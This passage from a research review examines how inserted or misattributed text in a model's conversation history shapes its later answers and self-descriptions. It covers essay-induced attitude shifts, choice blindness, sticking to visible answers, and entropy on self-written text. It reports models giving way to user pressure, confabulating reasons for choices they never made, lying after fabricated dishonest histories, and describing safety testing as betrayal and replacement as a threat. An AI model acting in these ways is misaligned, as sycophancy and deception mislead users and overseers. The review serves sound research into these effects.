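In induced compliance experiments, people are asked to write an essay arguing against their own view. Someone who opposes public health insurance, for example, might write in support of it. People often move towards the position they argued for, even though writing the essay gives them no new reason to change their mind, as Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kernels of Selfhood*. The shift is larger, or only appears, when people believe they chose to write the essay. If an employer ordered it, they can explain to themselves that they wrote it because of the order.

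Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance attributes the shift to discomfort. The writer has freely argued against their own view, and changes that view to ease the conflict. Daryl Bem's 1967 self-perception theory explains the shift without discomfort, proposing that people infer what they think from what they have done. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, which covers research on how people come to behave like their avatars, psychologists eventually accepted that both theories have a place, Bem's when a person's attitude is vague and Festinger's when the attitude and the action clearly conflict.

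Bem's account is easier to apply to a language model because it only requires an inference from a record of behaviour, which a conversation provides. It also suggests that inserted text should change weak preferences more than strong ones, as Wang and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.5.

Research on choice blindness gives people a false record of their own choices or answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes experiments in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked them why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and otherwise confidently explained a choice they had not made. When the researchers reversed people's answers about moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

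In follow-up studies that Wu cites, the false record also affected what people did afterwards. Their later choices between faces followed the swapped choice, and reversed political answers shifted how they intended to vote. These studies are the closest human parallel to inserting "I am careful" and then checking the receipts.

Wu also ran a new version with 50 online participants, who compared pairs of AI responses. On some trials, the page asking them to justify their choice showed the other response under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of them. Nine participants never objected to a swap but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. People can notice a false record and still go along with it, as models sometimes do with inserted text.

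### Essays for and against Putin

Lehr and colleagues tried induced compliance on GPT-4o in October 2024. In their first study, they had the model write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and, as a control, 50 about the normal distribution. For the Putin essays, they told the model that it could freely choose a side, but that they already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other.

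The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked the model to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, covering his leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision. They told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions". They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no rating could influence another. Because GPT-4o's ratings seemed to vary from day to day and between accounts, they always ran one conversation of each kind together.

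Lehr and colleagues combined the answers into a score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the conversations. The average was 1.04 after a favourable essay, −1.03 after a hostile one and almost exactly 0 after the control essay. So the model's ratings shifted toward the view in the essay it had written, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the essay.

The researchers misleadingly describe these effects as much larger than those usually found in people. Their measure, Cohen's $d$, divides the difference between two groups by the spread within them. That spread is smaller among 50 conversations with one model under the same prompt, which differ mostly through random sampling, than among 50 people, who differ in their politics and temperament. A small spread produces a large $d$ even if the ratings change only modestly.

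The second study tested the effect of choice with 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half of the prompts offered the same nominal choice as before. The other half ordered the model to write a particular essay and ended with a sentence such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The table gives the average standardized rating of Putin.

| Essay | Ordered | Nominal choice |
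|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The gap between the favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 when the researchers ordered the essay and 2.32 when they offered a choice. The choice wording therefore widened the gap by 0.56, or about a third. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.74 for that increase.

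Measured against the matching control, the choice wording increased the shift by similar amounts for favourable essays (0.29) and hostile ones (0.27). The unadjusted changes were further apart, at 0.40 for favourable essays and 0.17 for hostile ones, because the choice wording also slightly raised ratings in the control condition.

Lehr and colleagues had predicted that choice would make no difference, because a machine presumably has no sense of itself as an agent. They concluded from the result that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self". They do not claim that the model is conscious or has free will, and they think it most likely mimics a human pattern absorbed from text.

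### Simpler explanations for the shift

About three-quarters of the gap appeared even when the model had no choice. Being ordered to write an essay should change people's attitudes little, so this part of the effect does not look like the human one. The most likely explanation is that a 600-word essay full of praise makes further praise more probable. Lehr and colleagues accept that something like this may contribute, and base their argument on the gap being about a third larger when the model had a choice.

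Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object to the whole interpretation. They repeated the first study three times, varying whether the model wrote the essay or received a finished one from the user. They ran it once in the chat interface, once through the API, and once with the entire conversation in a single message, with each part labelled as the model's or the user's. The ratings followed the essay in every condition, whoever had written it.

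The version with a single message is the most informative because only the label changes, while the role of the message stays the same.

The results are good evidence that an essay can shift the ratings even when it isn't the model's own. They don't show that attribution has no effect, because the shift could still be larger when the model wrote the essay. Cummins and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's because all of it becomes part of the same context. That context also includes the markers for each speaker.

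Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second study, so their experiments did not test the effect of choice. They argue instead that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can have large effects on a model's output, and that nothing in the original study shows that the choice wording is different from any other such change.

The wording of the prompts partly supports this objection. Both versions mention essays for and against Putin. The version with a choice then explains why the researchers need more of one kind and politely asks for an essay on either side, while the version without a choice demands one kind and includes the words "I insist". Any of these differences could affect the ratings without the model representing anything as its own choice. For example, "I insist" may suggest a biased client and so make the model's later assessment more guarded. The 900 conversations give a precise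 estimate for one wording of each instruction, but they don't show that other ways of offering a choice would have the same effect.

Lehr and colleagues checked whether the choice wording had led to more persuasive essays. They asked Claude 3.5 to rate all 600 Putin essays on qualities including clarity and how favourably they portrayed him. Adjusting for these ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice, so better writing is an unlikely explanation, although the essays could have differed in ways the ratings missed. A stricter test would place the essays written under orders, unchanged, after the prompt that offers a choice. The essays would then be identical in both conditions, so any difference would have to come from the instructions.

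Choice could also matter without the model having a self. An essay written under orders mostly shows what the boss wants, so it is weaker evidence of the writer's views than an essay the writer freely chose to write. A model that predicts what the writer would say next should therefore give more extreme ratings after a free choice, even if it treats the writer as just another character. This is Bem's account with an outside reader in place of the person. To test it, researchers could give the transcripts to a different model and ask what their writer really thinks of Putin. If choice affected its guesses to the same degree, the original result could be explained without a sense of self.

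In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as human, since they had described its behaviour as mimicry. They also offer new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence. However, they had made their wording somewhat stronger by changing "cognitive consistency" in the preprint's title to "cognitive dissonance" in the published version. Dissonance implies discomfort, which ratings of Putin cannot show.

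The study is at best indirect evidence about self-descriptions, because it measured an opinion about the subject of the essay. A researcher could still adapt its method by asking a model to write a short account of itself as a careless assistant, with or without a nominal choice, and then giving it the receipts. Because the model would write the text itself, the account should avoid much of the foreign style that makes inserted statements easy to recognize.

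### Keeping an answer because it is one's own

An essay has so much content that any effect of authorship is hard to see. Kumaran and colleagues instead used the single letter of a multiple-choice answer, which has almost no content. They showed that models tend to stick to an earlier answer they can see, and also tested whether that answer has to be the model's own.

The researchers focused on Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. In the next message, the researchers described the answer of another model, which they had invented and given a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They said that this model had given the same answer, the opposite answer or an answer that they hid. Gemma then gave a final answer. In half of the conditions, the researchers left its first answer visible in its own turn, and in the rest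 they replaced it with "xx". They knew the first answer in both cases, so they could count how often the model changed it.

In another experiment, they told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The table shows the share of first answers that changed, averaged across the kinds of advice.

| Credited writer of the first answer | Answer hidden | Answer shown | Reduction when shown |
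|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 32.5% | 13.1% | 19.4 points |
| Another model | 31.3% | 33.2% | −1.9 points |

Seeing its own answer made the model much less likely to change it, while seeing an answer credited to another model made no significant difference. The attribution effect, which is the difference between the two reductions, is 21.3 percentage points.

This result is the closest to a measured attribution effect in the experiments on inserted and misattributed text. The comparison was meant to vary the credited writer, and it measured the model's behavior rather than its self-description. The similar rates with the answer hidden also suggest that the two experiments were about equally difficult.

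The main limitation is that the two rows come from separate experiments with different prompts. In the main experiment, the researchers invited the model to change "your original answer", which makes little sense if another model gave it. The model may therefore have been deciding whether to revise an answer in one experiment and simply answering the question in the other. It could stick to its answer more when invited to revise it, because people often decline such invitations. A better test would use the same neutral request for a final answer in both versions.

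Showing Gemma its first answer has a well-established effect. When the advice opposed that answer, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the adviser's was hidden, Gemma never changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues also calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. Seeing its first answer raised its confidence in that option by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

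One possible explanation is that models rely more on text in the conversation than on facts recalled from training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the conversation along with the earlier answer. The model still changed its answer much less often when its earlier answer was visible (17.2%) than when it wasn't (33.2%). GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers.

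The researchers attribute this to a drive for self-consistency, and suggest that the model may treat its earlier choice as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it. The second idea is close to Bem's: if a model answered "b", it presumably had a reason, so "b" is probably right. But an answer from another model of similar size should then count as evidence too, and it had no measurable effect on Gemma. The invented adviser, whose accuracy the researchers had stated, did influence Gemma. The other model's answer may have had no effect because Gemma was told only that model's size.

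The result also seems to conflict with the finding by Khullar and colleagues that explicitly telling a model it was the author of an action had little effect on how leniently it rated that action. Both findings could hold if the conversation format already leads the model to treat whatever is in its own turn as its own. Telling the model that it wrote the text would then add very little, while naming another writer would undo that attribution.

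The contrast with the Putin essays has a similar explanation. A long essay influences what follows through its arguments and tone, whoever wrote it. The letter "b" has neither, so almost all of its influence must come from the model having given it as an answer. "I am a careful assistant" is between the two but much closer in length to the letter, which gives some reason to expect that authorship matters for short self-descriptions. However, Gemma only had to repeat an answer to the same question, while a model that has called itself careful has to apply a general trait to a new task.

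### Choices the model did not make

Wu's study of choice blindness also tested 15 models from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Gemini. Each model read a pair of responses, chose the better one and explained why. The experimenter then replied in one of three ways:

- **Calm misattribution.** The experimenter wrote "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had chosen B, and asked what made A stronger.
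- **Pressure.** The experimenter named the model's choice correctly but pushed it to change its mind.
- **Control.** The experimenter used the same words as in the calm misattribution, but with the correct letter.

The control shows how often a model changes its choice merely because someone asks about it again. Every model went through 200 pairs in each condition, which gave 8,722 usable trials.

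When someone calmly misreported a model's choice, nine of the 15 models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in between 4.1% and 33.0%. Models gave way far more often when someone objected to their choice. The median rate was 91.4% across 13 models, after Wu excluded two because of a flaw in the procedure. Models that had correctly insisted on their choice when it was misreported usually abandoned it under objection. They could find out what they had chosen, so they gave way more out of compliance than because they had lost track.

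In Wu's experiment, the model's true first answer was still in the conversation, usually with a paragraph of reasons, so the model only had to read it to reject the false claim. A person in the face experiment has only a memory to check against. The low acceptance rates therefore do not show that models know their own choices better than people do. The experiment tested whether a model follows its own earlier answer or the user's conflicting account of it. When the user was calm, most models followed their own answer.

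Wu limited the first answer to a bare letter, so that less of the true record was available. Four models then accepted the false choice significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose the most, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most models did not show the surge from near zero to over 50% that Wu's abstract describes. Six rejected nearly all the false claims with or without their earlier reasons, and one accepted fewer of them when the reasons were gone.

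A single letter is enough to show that the claim is false, so it is not obvious why the reasons should matter. A paragraph arguing for B may make a sudden case for A much less probable, regardless of who chose what. The increase would then be a loss of the text effect rather than a failure of self-knowledge.

Models were also more likely to accept a false claim about their choice when their original preference was weak. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 99 of 100 false claims. In one case where it accepted the claim, it had first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised A for addressing the user's request directly. This closely resembles the confident explanations people gave for faces they had not chosen. But the user had asked why A was better, and a model trained to be helpful may supply reasons on request, so accepting the claim doesn't prove that the model treats the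 choice as its own. Researchers would need to remove the request for reasons and test whether the false choice affects later comparisons, as it did in people.

Wu's method resembles the condition in the bookkeeping experiment where the user writes "Earlier you told me, 'I am a careful assistant.'" Wu's low acceptance rates probably don't apply to that condition, because the conversation contains no earlier statement that contradicts the user. To copy the face experiment more closely, a researcher would have to change the model's first answer so that it supported the false claim.

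### Choices that were never written down

A person whose chosen face was swapped for another did make a real choice beforehand, but it is less clear what a model's real choice would be if the conversation did not record it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) examines this with a guessing game. The user asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". After a few more questions, the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7".

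Shkolnikov argues that the model's answer of 7 doesn't show that it had 7 in mind all along. With fixed weights, the model's internal state depends entirely on the tokens it has processed. Suppose the researcher repeats the game with the sampling temperature at 0, which removes the randomness, and raises it only for the final answer. Every run then has the same tokens and the same internal state until the model reveals its number. If it answers "7" in one run and "3" in another, the difference must have arisen while it was generating the answer, so an instruction to choose secretly doesn't give each game its own hidden number.

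The model may still favour some numbers, and Shkolnikov accepts that models can contain internal representations of things they haven't written. The argument rules out only a choice that differs between runs with identical text. A reasoning model could write its number in its hidden reasoning. The choice would then exist as text, but later turns could use it only if the reasoning stayed in the context.

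Shkolnikov uses the term deferred commitment for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. Luo and colleagues made a related assumption in a study that Shkolnikov criticizes. A model's answers about a secret concept drifted as the conversation went on, and the researchers took this to mean that its belief had changed. But each new question also changed the context, so the model may only have been producing a new answer from new text.

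A written choice is different because any later question can refer to it. In Wu's pilot, DeepSeek-V3 made 99 corrections out of 100, which shows how reliably a model can refer to an earlier choice when that choice and its reasons are in the conversation.

The same argument applies to the free choice in *Kernels of Selfhood*. After GPT-4o chose to praise Putin, the conversation contained only the instructions and the essay. If a researcher inserted an identical essay after the same prompt, the distribution of ratings would be the same, so whether GPT-4o "really" chose could make no difference to what it did next.

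This makes inserted self-descriptions a more reasonable test than they might seem. The model has no hidden memory of what it said, so when a researcher writes "I am a careless assistant" into an earlier turn, the sentence can conflict only with the rest of the conversation and with the habits and preferences that training has built into the weights.

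## Experiments that edit or supply a record of past conduct

In a conversation, an assistant usually says little about itself but does a lot of work, and the record of that work shows traits the assistant hasn't described. For example, if an assistant overlooks two wrong totals, anyone who reads the conversation could conclude that it is careless, even though it never said so.

A record of conduct is a useful comparison for the bookkeeping experiment. Suppose "I am a careless assistant" doesn't change how many wrong totals the model overlooks in the receipts, but a fabricated history in which the assistant overlooks two makes the model overlook more. Then context can change how the model checks, and the sentence failed for some other reason. If the history has no effect either, the model's habit of checking is probably too stable for a few lines of text to change.

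However, a history of missed totals gives the model examples to copy, so it may only repeat the form of the earlier replies. To find out whether the history changed something more general, a researcher would have to test a different kind of care, such as whether the model notices that an email has the wrong address.

### Replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged"

Li and colleagues deleted a model's earlier replies to test how much they affect its work. They used 627 tasks in six families, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents, and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3-14B. A simulated user revealed each task piece by piece over several messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, all five models scored between 0.137 and 0.224 lower this way than when they received the whole task at once.

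The models' own replies could be one cause, since a model may guess at a missing detail and then build on the guess. The researchers therefore replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", replayed the recorded user messages, and had the same model write the last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, an increase of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041).

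On a subset of 264 conversations, replacing each original reply with the single word "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069, and repeating the word to the length of the original reply raised them by 0.068. The shorter context therefore probably doesn't explain the gain. The control is imperfect, because the repeated word is strange text that could affect a model in other ways.

The average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required the right function calls, but lowered them by 0.133 on coding. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average over all tasks by 0.149, while the other four models improved. One plausible reason for the difference between tasks is that a model can build on its earlier code, but may repeat the mistake of calling a function too early.

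In pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failed conversations became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successful conversations became failures.

Li and colleagues then looked for the replies responsible. They took 237 conversations in which the model had done much worse than when given the whole task at once, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model regenerate everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score. In the average conversation, 31.5% of replacements helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% did harm. The reply's distance from the final request hardly affected the result.

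The 63.7% is probably too high an estimate of how often a single reply spoils a conversation, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each. In the pass-or-fail tasks, every chosen conversation had ended in failure, so a replacement could only help or make no difference. Of those 157 conversations, 76 had at least one replacement that led to success. The other 80 conversations came from tasks with graded scores, where any rise counted, and at least one replacement raised the score in 75 of them.

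Chance also contributed. The researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, with sampling randomness turned off, and only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

These results show that a model's earlier replies can change its later work, but a task score can't show whether they changed its character. Deleting a reply removes its facts, guesses, format and tone together. A model that does better after a wrong guess is deleted has one fewer error to build on, which doesn't mean it has become more careful. Li and colleagues also didn't credit the same replies to another assistant, so their experiment can't measure the effect of who the replies are attributed to.

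A researcher studying character could keep the content of the earlier replies the same and change only the conduct they display. In one history, the assistant would report a figure after checking it, and in the other it would report the same figure without checking. The researcher would then measure how often the model checks something in a different task.

### Measuring whether a behaviour repeats

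Refusal and sycophancy are closer to character than a task score is. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured whether these behaviours and hallucination tend to continue once they have occurred. They ran 100 conversations for each combination of model and dataset, using three open-weight models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The first turn was a demonstration. The model then answered a series of related questions with its own earlier answers, unedited, in the context.

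The researchers marked each answer by whether the behaviour was present ($+$) or absent ($-$), mostly by searching for wrong answers or typical phrases. Their measure of carryover adds the probability that a behaviour follows itself to the probability that its absence follows its absence:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(T) = P(+ \mid +) + P(- \mid -).$$

Here $T$ is the table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and the sum of its diagonal is its trace. Since $P(- \mid -) = 1 - P(+ \mid -)$, the measure can also be written as

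$$\mathrm{Tr}(T) - 1 = P(+ \mid +) - P(+ \mid -).$$

The trace minus 1 is therefore the difference between how often the behaviour follows an answer that shows it and how often it follows one that doesn't. If the trace is exactly 1, the previous answer doesn't help predict the next one. The figures below are averages over the three models.

| Behaviour | Rate after itself | Rate after its absence | Trace |
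|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 0.55 | 0.23 | 1.33 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.57 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 0.30 | 1.59 |

Carryover was weak for hallucination, somewhat stronger for sycophancy, and strong for refusal. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns. On Natural Questions, the models gave a wrong answer after 74% of their wrong answers and after 62% of their correct ones. Simhi and colleagues write that hallucinations there reinforce later ones, but most of the 74% comes from the questions being hard.

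The larger problem is that the trace does not measure influence. The researchers sorted the questions so that neighbouring ones were similar, and similar requests tend to get similar treatment. In an invented example, a model refuses 90% of requests in half of its conversations, which are about weapons, and 30% in the other half, which are about medicine. Its earlier answers have no effect on later ones. A refusal is still followed by another 75% of the time, and a non-refusal by another 62.5% of the time, so the trace is 1.375.

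When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the carryover weakened. They conclude that history has more influence in a coherent conversation. But shuffling also separates similar questions, so it would weaken the carryover if their similarity were the cause. Because the researchers did not edit the history, they can't rule out a shared cause of the earlier and later behavior.

Some of the carryover may still be real, since Kumaran and colleagues found that merely showing Gemma its earlier answer made it less likely to change that answer. A direct test would keep the harmful requests the same, replace one of the model's refusals with a fabricated answer, and record whether it refuses the next request.

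### A character with a good or bad past

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) assigns the history directly. In its benchmark, MoralLedger, the prompt begins "You are Alex" and states one thing Alex did last week. It then presents an unrelated decision. In one case, a utility company has credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and Alex can return all, half or none of it.

The deeds came from a public collection of everyday actions that people had rated good, neutral or bad. "Having an opinion", for example, was rated neutral. The researchers tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 120 pairings of histories and decisions. They measured the probability that a model gave to each option, and rotated the option letters so that a preference for "A" could not affect the result.

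The table shows how much a good or bad deed, compared with a neutral one, changed the probability of the most moral option, in percentage points. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model | After a good deed | After a bad deed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7* | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1* | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3* | −1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2* | −2.2 |
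| Ministral 8B | +1.8* | +0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Psychologists have observed that people may act consistently with their past conduct, treat a good deed as a licence to be selfish, or compensate for a bad deed with a good one. The models mostly showed consistency after good deeds. None showed licensing, which would appear as a negative number in the first column.

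The evidence about bad deeds is much weaker. La Cava and Tagarelli report compensation in Ministral, but the interval for the effect runs from −0.1 to +2.0 points, so it could easily be noise. They also report signs of compensation in Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral when they gave Alex several bad deeds instead of one. For most models, bad deeds may have had too little influence to measure. That would fit the experiments on inserted preferences, where models resisted text that opposed their usual behaviour.

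The researchers also ran a version of the bystander control, crediting the good deed to another named person instead of Alex. In Gemma 2 9B, Alex's good deed raised the log-odds of the moral choice by 1.044, which nearly triples the odds. The other person's good deed raised the log-odds by 0.589. More than half of the effect therefore came from the presence of a good deed in the prompt, regardless of who did it. The remaining 0.455, with an interval from 0.052 to 0.873, depended on whose deed it was.

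Crediting the deed to another person significantly weakened its effect in four of the eight models, but the other person's deed still had a significant effect in three. The researchers also tested pleasant events with no moral content. Moral deeds had a significantly larger effect than these events in only two models, so some of the apparent response to Alex's morals may have been a response to a cheerful prompt.

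This comparison resembles the split between a text effect and an attribution effect, but it concerns Alex, not the model. The model read about the deeds in the user's message, where they belonged to a character the researchers asked it to play, and nothing in the conversation suggested that the assistant had done them. A model could do well at writing Alex as a consistent character even if its own record had no influence on it.

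The effect on the assistant's own character could well be smaller. The prompt contains almost nothing else about Alex, so a single deed is most of the evidence about who Alex is. Post-training may have fixed the default Assistant's character much more firmly than the prompt fixes Alex's.

La Cava and Tagarelli also found that effects accumulate. In five models, the log-odds of the moral choice rose steadily as they replaced neutral deeds with good ones in a list of three. If one fabricated act of carelessness has no effect, a researcher should therefore try several.

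### Continuing a liar's conversation

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) wanted examples of lies for training lie detectors, but models seldom lie without a reason. One of their methods was to put lies in the assistant's earlier turns and let the model continue the conversation.

They built each conversation in four steps:

1. They wrote a scenario with a note of the true facts. In one, a technician has certified a used car battery at 92% of its original capacity, although the test result was 74%.
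2. A model played the technician under instructions to stick to the false figure, while another model played a buyer. They talked for four, six or eight exchanges.
3. The researchers deleted the instructions to lie. The note with the true figure stayed in the system prompt, and the technician's replies stayed in the assistant's turns.
4. A model wrote the next reply, to a pointed question about the false claim.

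The model now had the correct figure, no instruction to deceive anyone, and a history in which it had apparently deceived someone. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that this kind of history "frequently leads to a lie". The dataset can't show how frequently, because they balanced it with equal numbers of truthful and false replies. They also obtained 4,311 of the 7,412 final replies by temporarily adding an instruction to be truthful or deceptive.

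Not every history from a lying persona contained the planned lie. In one published example, a clinic director is told to hide which donor's sample the clinic used, but names the right donor in the first reply. The final reply is also truthful. Anyone who adapts this method should check what the earlier turns claim rather than infer it from the persona.

Even a high rate of lying would have two possible explanations. The history may have made the model continue as a dishonest character, or the model may have repeated "92%" because the figure was already in its earlier replies, as Gemma tended to stick to a visible answer. The design can't separate these explanations because the final question concerns the same claim as the earlier lies. A question about a different battery, whose true capacity is also in the note, would better test the first explanation.

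A bad record may also influence newer models less, as it did when Wang and colleagues used transcripts of misconduct. Those transcripts showed sabotage and similar acts, which a model may recognize as wrong more easily than a false figure for a battery.

### Removing the history of a self-narrative

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) removed the history in a setting where models talk about themselves. They treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients and asked open questions about their past, work and relationships. The three models described their training as a chaotic childhood, their safety testing as betrayal, and their eventual replacement as a lasting threat. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client.

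A story like this could build up during the conversation, with each answer supplying material for the next. To test this, the researchers ran 200 sessions. In half, the model's context included all its earlier answers, and in the other half, they asked each question in a fresh conversation. They also varied the interviewer's warmth and whether the session was therapy or an ordinary autobiographical interview. Coders who did not know each session's condition counted recurring themes, such as punishment, shame and replaceability, and the researchers combined the counts into an index for each session.

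The sessions without history kept 96.4% of the index. The difference was 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.41. This rules out a difference of 0.5 standard deviations but not one of 0.3, so a modest overall effect of history remains possible. The effect also varied between models, mainly because of Grok.

Conversation history had a clearer effect on how the narrative developed. The number of themes rose by 0.044 per turn when models could see the earlier answers, and fell by 0.037 per question when each question began a new conversation. The researchers also changed the subject and then returned to personal questions. On the first personal question after the change, models without the history produced 75.2% as many themes as models with it. The gap was large for ChatGPT and Grok but small for Gemini.

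Khadangi and colleagues conclude that conversational history amplifies the pattern but does not create it. They point out that the first answer contained an average of 2.33 themes in both conditions. Finding themes before any narrative could accumulate supports their conclusion. The equal averages add no evidence, since no model has any history at the first question.

Each fresh conversation kept the interviewer's framing, so some influence from the context remained. Framing the interview as therapy raised the index by half a standard deviation compared with the ordinary interview, a much larger effect than that of conversation history. Part of what survived the reset may therefore have come from the framing rather than from a stable account in the models' weights.

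In another experiment, the researchers left the history in place but told the model halfway through that its emotional account was wrong and gave it a technical one instead. The themes did not detectably decrease over the 25 sessions, possibly because the researchers mentioned punishment and training in the correction itself. Telling the model to treat its earlier self-descriptions as unreliable and start afresh reduced the themes by 0.67 per answer, and Gemini accounted for much of that drop.

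All of these outcomes are statements a model makes about itself, so they can't show whether a model that describes itself as punished and ashamed also works differently. They do matter for the baseline of an insertion experiment. If a model can produce much the same account of itself in every fresh conversation, that account is present even in runs with nothing added, and an inserted "I am careless" has to compete with it.

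## What measurements inside the model show

The experiments described so far inferred a statement's influence from what the model wrote afterwards. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also measure the probabilities it computes and the activity in its layers. These measurements may help explain why models sometimes follow inserted text and sometimes depart from it. The evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments below inserted a self-description and then gave the model an unrelated task.

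### Entropy and surprise

Entropy, the measure of how widely a model's predictions spread, has the formula

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Its unit is the nat. Suppose a model can only write "right" or "wrong" about the total on a receipt. If each word has a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the highest possible for two options. If "right" has a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.06 nats.

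Surprise measures how unlikely a token was, and equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If a model gives "right" a probability of 99% and "wrong" a probability of 1%, "right" has a surprise of 0.01 nats and "wrong" has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Entropy is the average surprise of tokens that a model samples from its own probabilities. Text from another writer usually has a higher average surprise.

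Authorship explains only part of the three- to fourfold drop in entropy that G. and Lindsey found on a model's own text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, which also differ from chat replies in subject and format.

To isolate the effect of authorship, the researchers gave the same 20 questions to five models from different developers and measured each model's entropy while it processed every model's answers in the assistant's turn. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, which would not have happened if one model's answers had been the easiest for all five to predict. The base version of Llama, which has had no post-training, had about the same entropy whoever had written the answers.

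The advantage for a model's own answers was almost absent in the smallest models and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in the largest. But the overall ratio of three to four held in every size class, so in the small models most of it must come from something other than authorship, such as the chat format.

The developers of OLMo-3 32B published a version from each stage of post-training, so it is possible to see when the effect appears. The base model's entropy was no lower on its own text than on other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, entropy was lower on its own text in the assistant's turn, but higher in a user message or with no chat format. After the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, entropy was lower on its own text in all three formats. Reinforcement learning on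 tasks with checkable answers then widened the gap.

G. and Lindsey were surprised that the first two stages succeeded, because neither requires a model to learn from its own output. They suggest that training makes the model more confident in assistant replies generally, and that this confidence then builds on itself.

### From a surprising word to a less certain reply

One proposed explanation is that a model's predictions become less certain after it processes a surprising token. To test this, G. and Lindsey held a context fixed, added one token, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the most likely to quite unlikely ones. If $H$ is the entropy before the added token, $S$ is that token's surprise and $\Delta H$ is the change in entropy, the results roughly followed

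$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta.$$

Under the first term, entropy rises after a token more surprising than expected and falls after a less surprising one. The sensitivity $a$ was similar for chat prompts, web text and the base model. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. But the chat measurements all came from the very start of a reply. The first word often settles how a reply will go, so the drop may be smaller later.

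The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that tracked surprise. They added this pattern to the network's activity or subtracted it, a technique called steering. Output entropy rose when they added the pattern and fell when they subtracted it. Steering with a similar pattern for entropy hardly changed the output. This is good evidence that the internal measure of surprise is one cause of the model's uncertainty, although it doesn't explain how.

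Prefills can raise entropy well beyond the next word. When asked to "think of a food", a post-trained model tends to settle on one food before it writes anything, while the base model names many different foods across samples. The researchers asked the model to describe haggis, took the opening "Haggis is" from its answer, and prefilled it after the request to think of a food. In all eight subjects they tested, the post-trained model's entropy over the next 300 or so tokens was higher than when the same opening followed the request that produced it. In the base model, entropy was lower.

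A trained assistant probably assigns a lower probability to "I am a careless assistant" than to "I am a careful assistant". If inserting the less likely sentence makes the model's later predictions less certain, it could change the results of the bookkeeping experiment without making the model careless. A model that normally flags 95% of wrong totals can improve by at most five percentage points, so greater uncertainty would mostly lower the rate.

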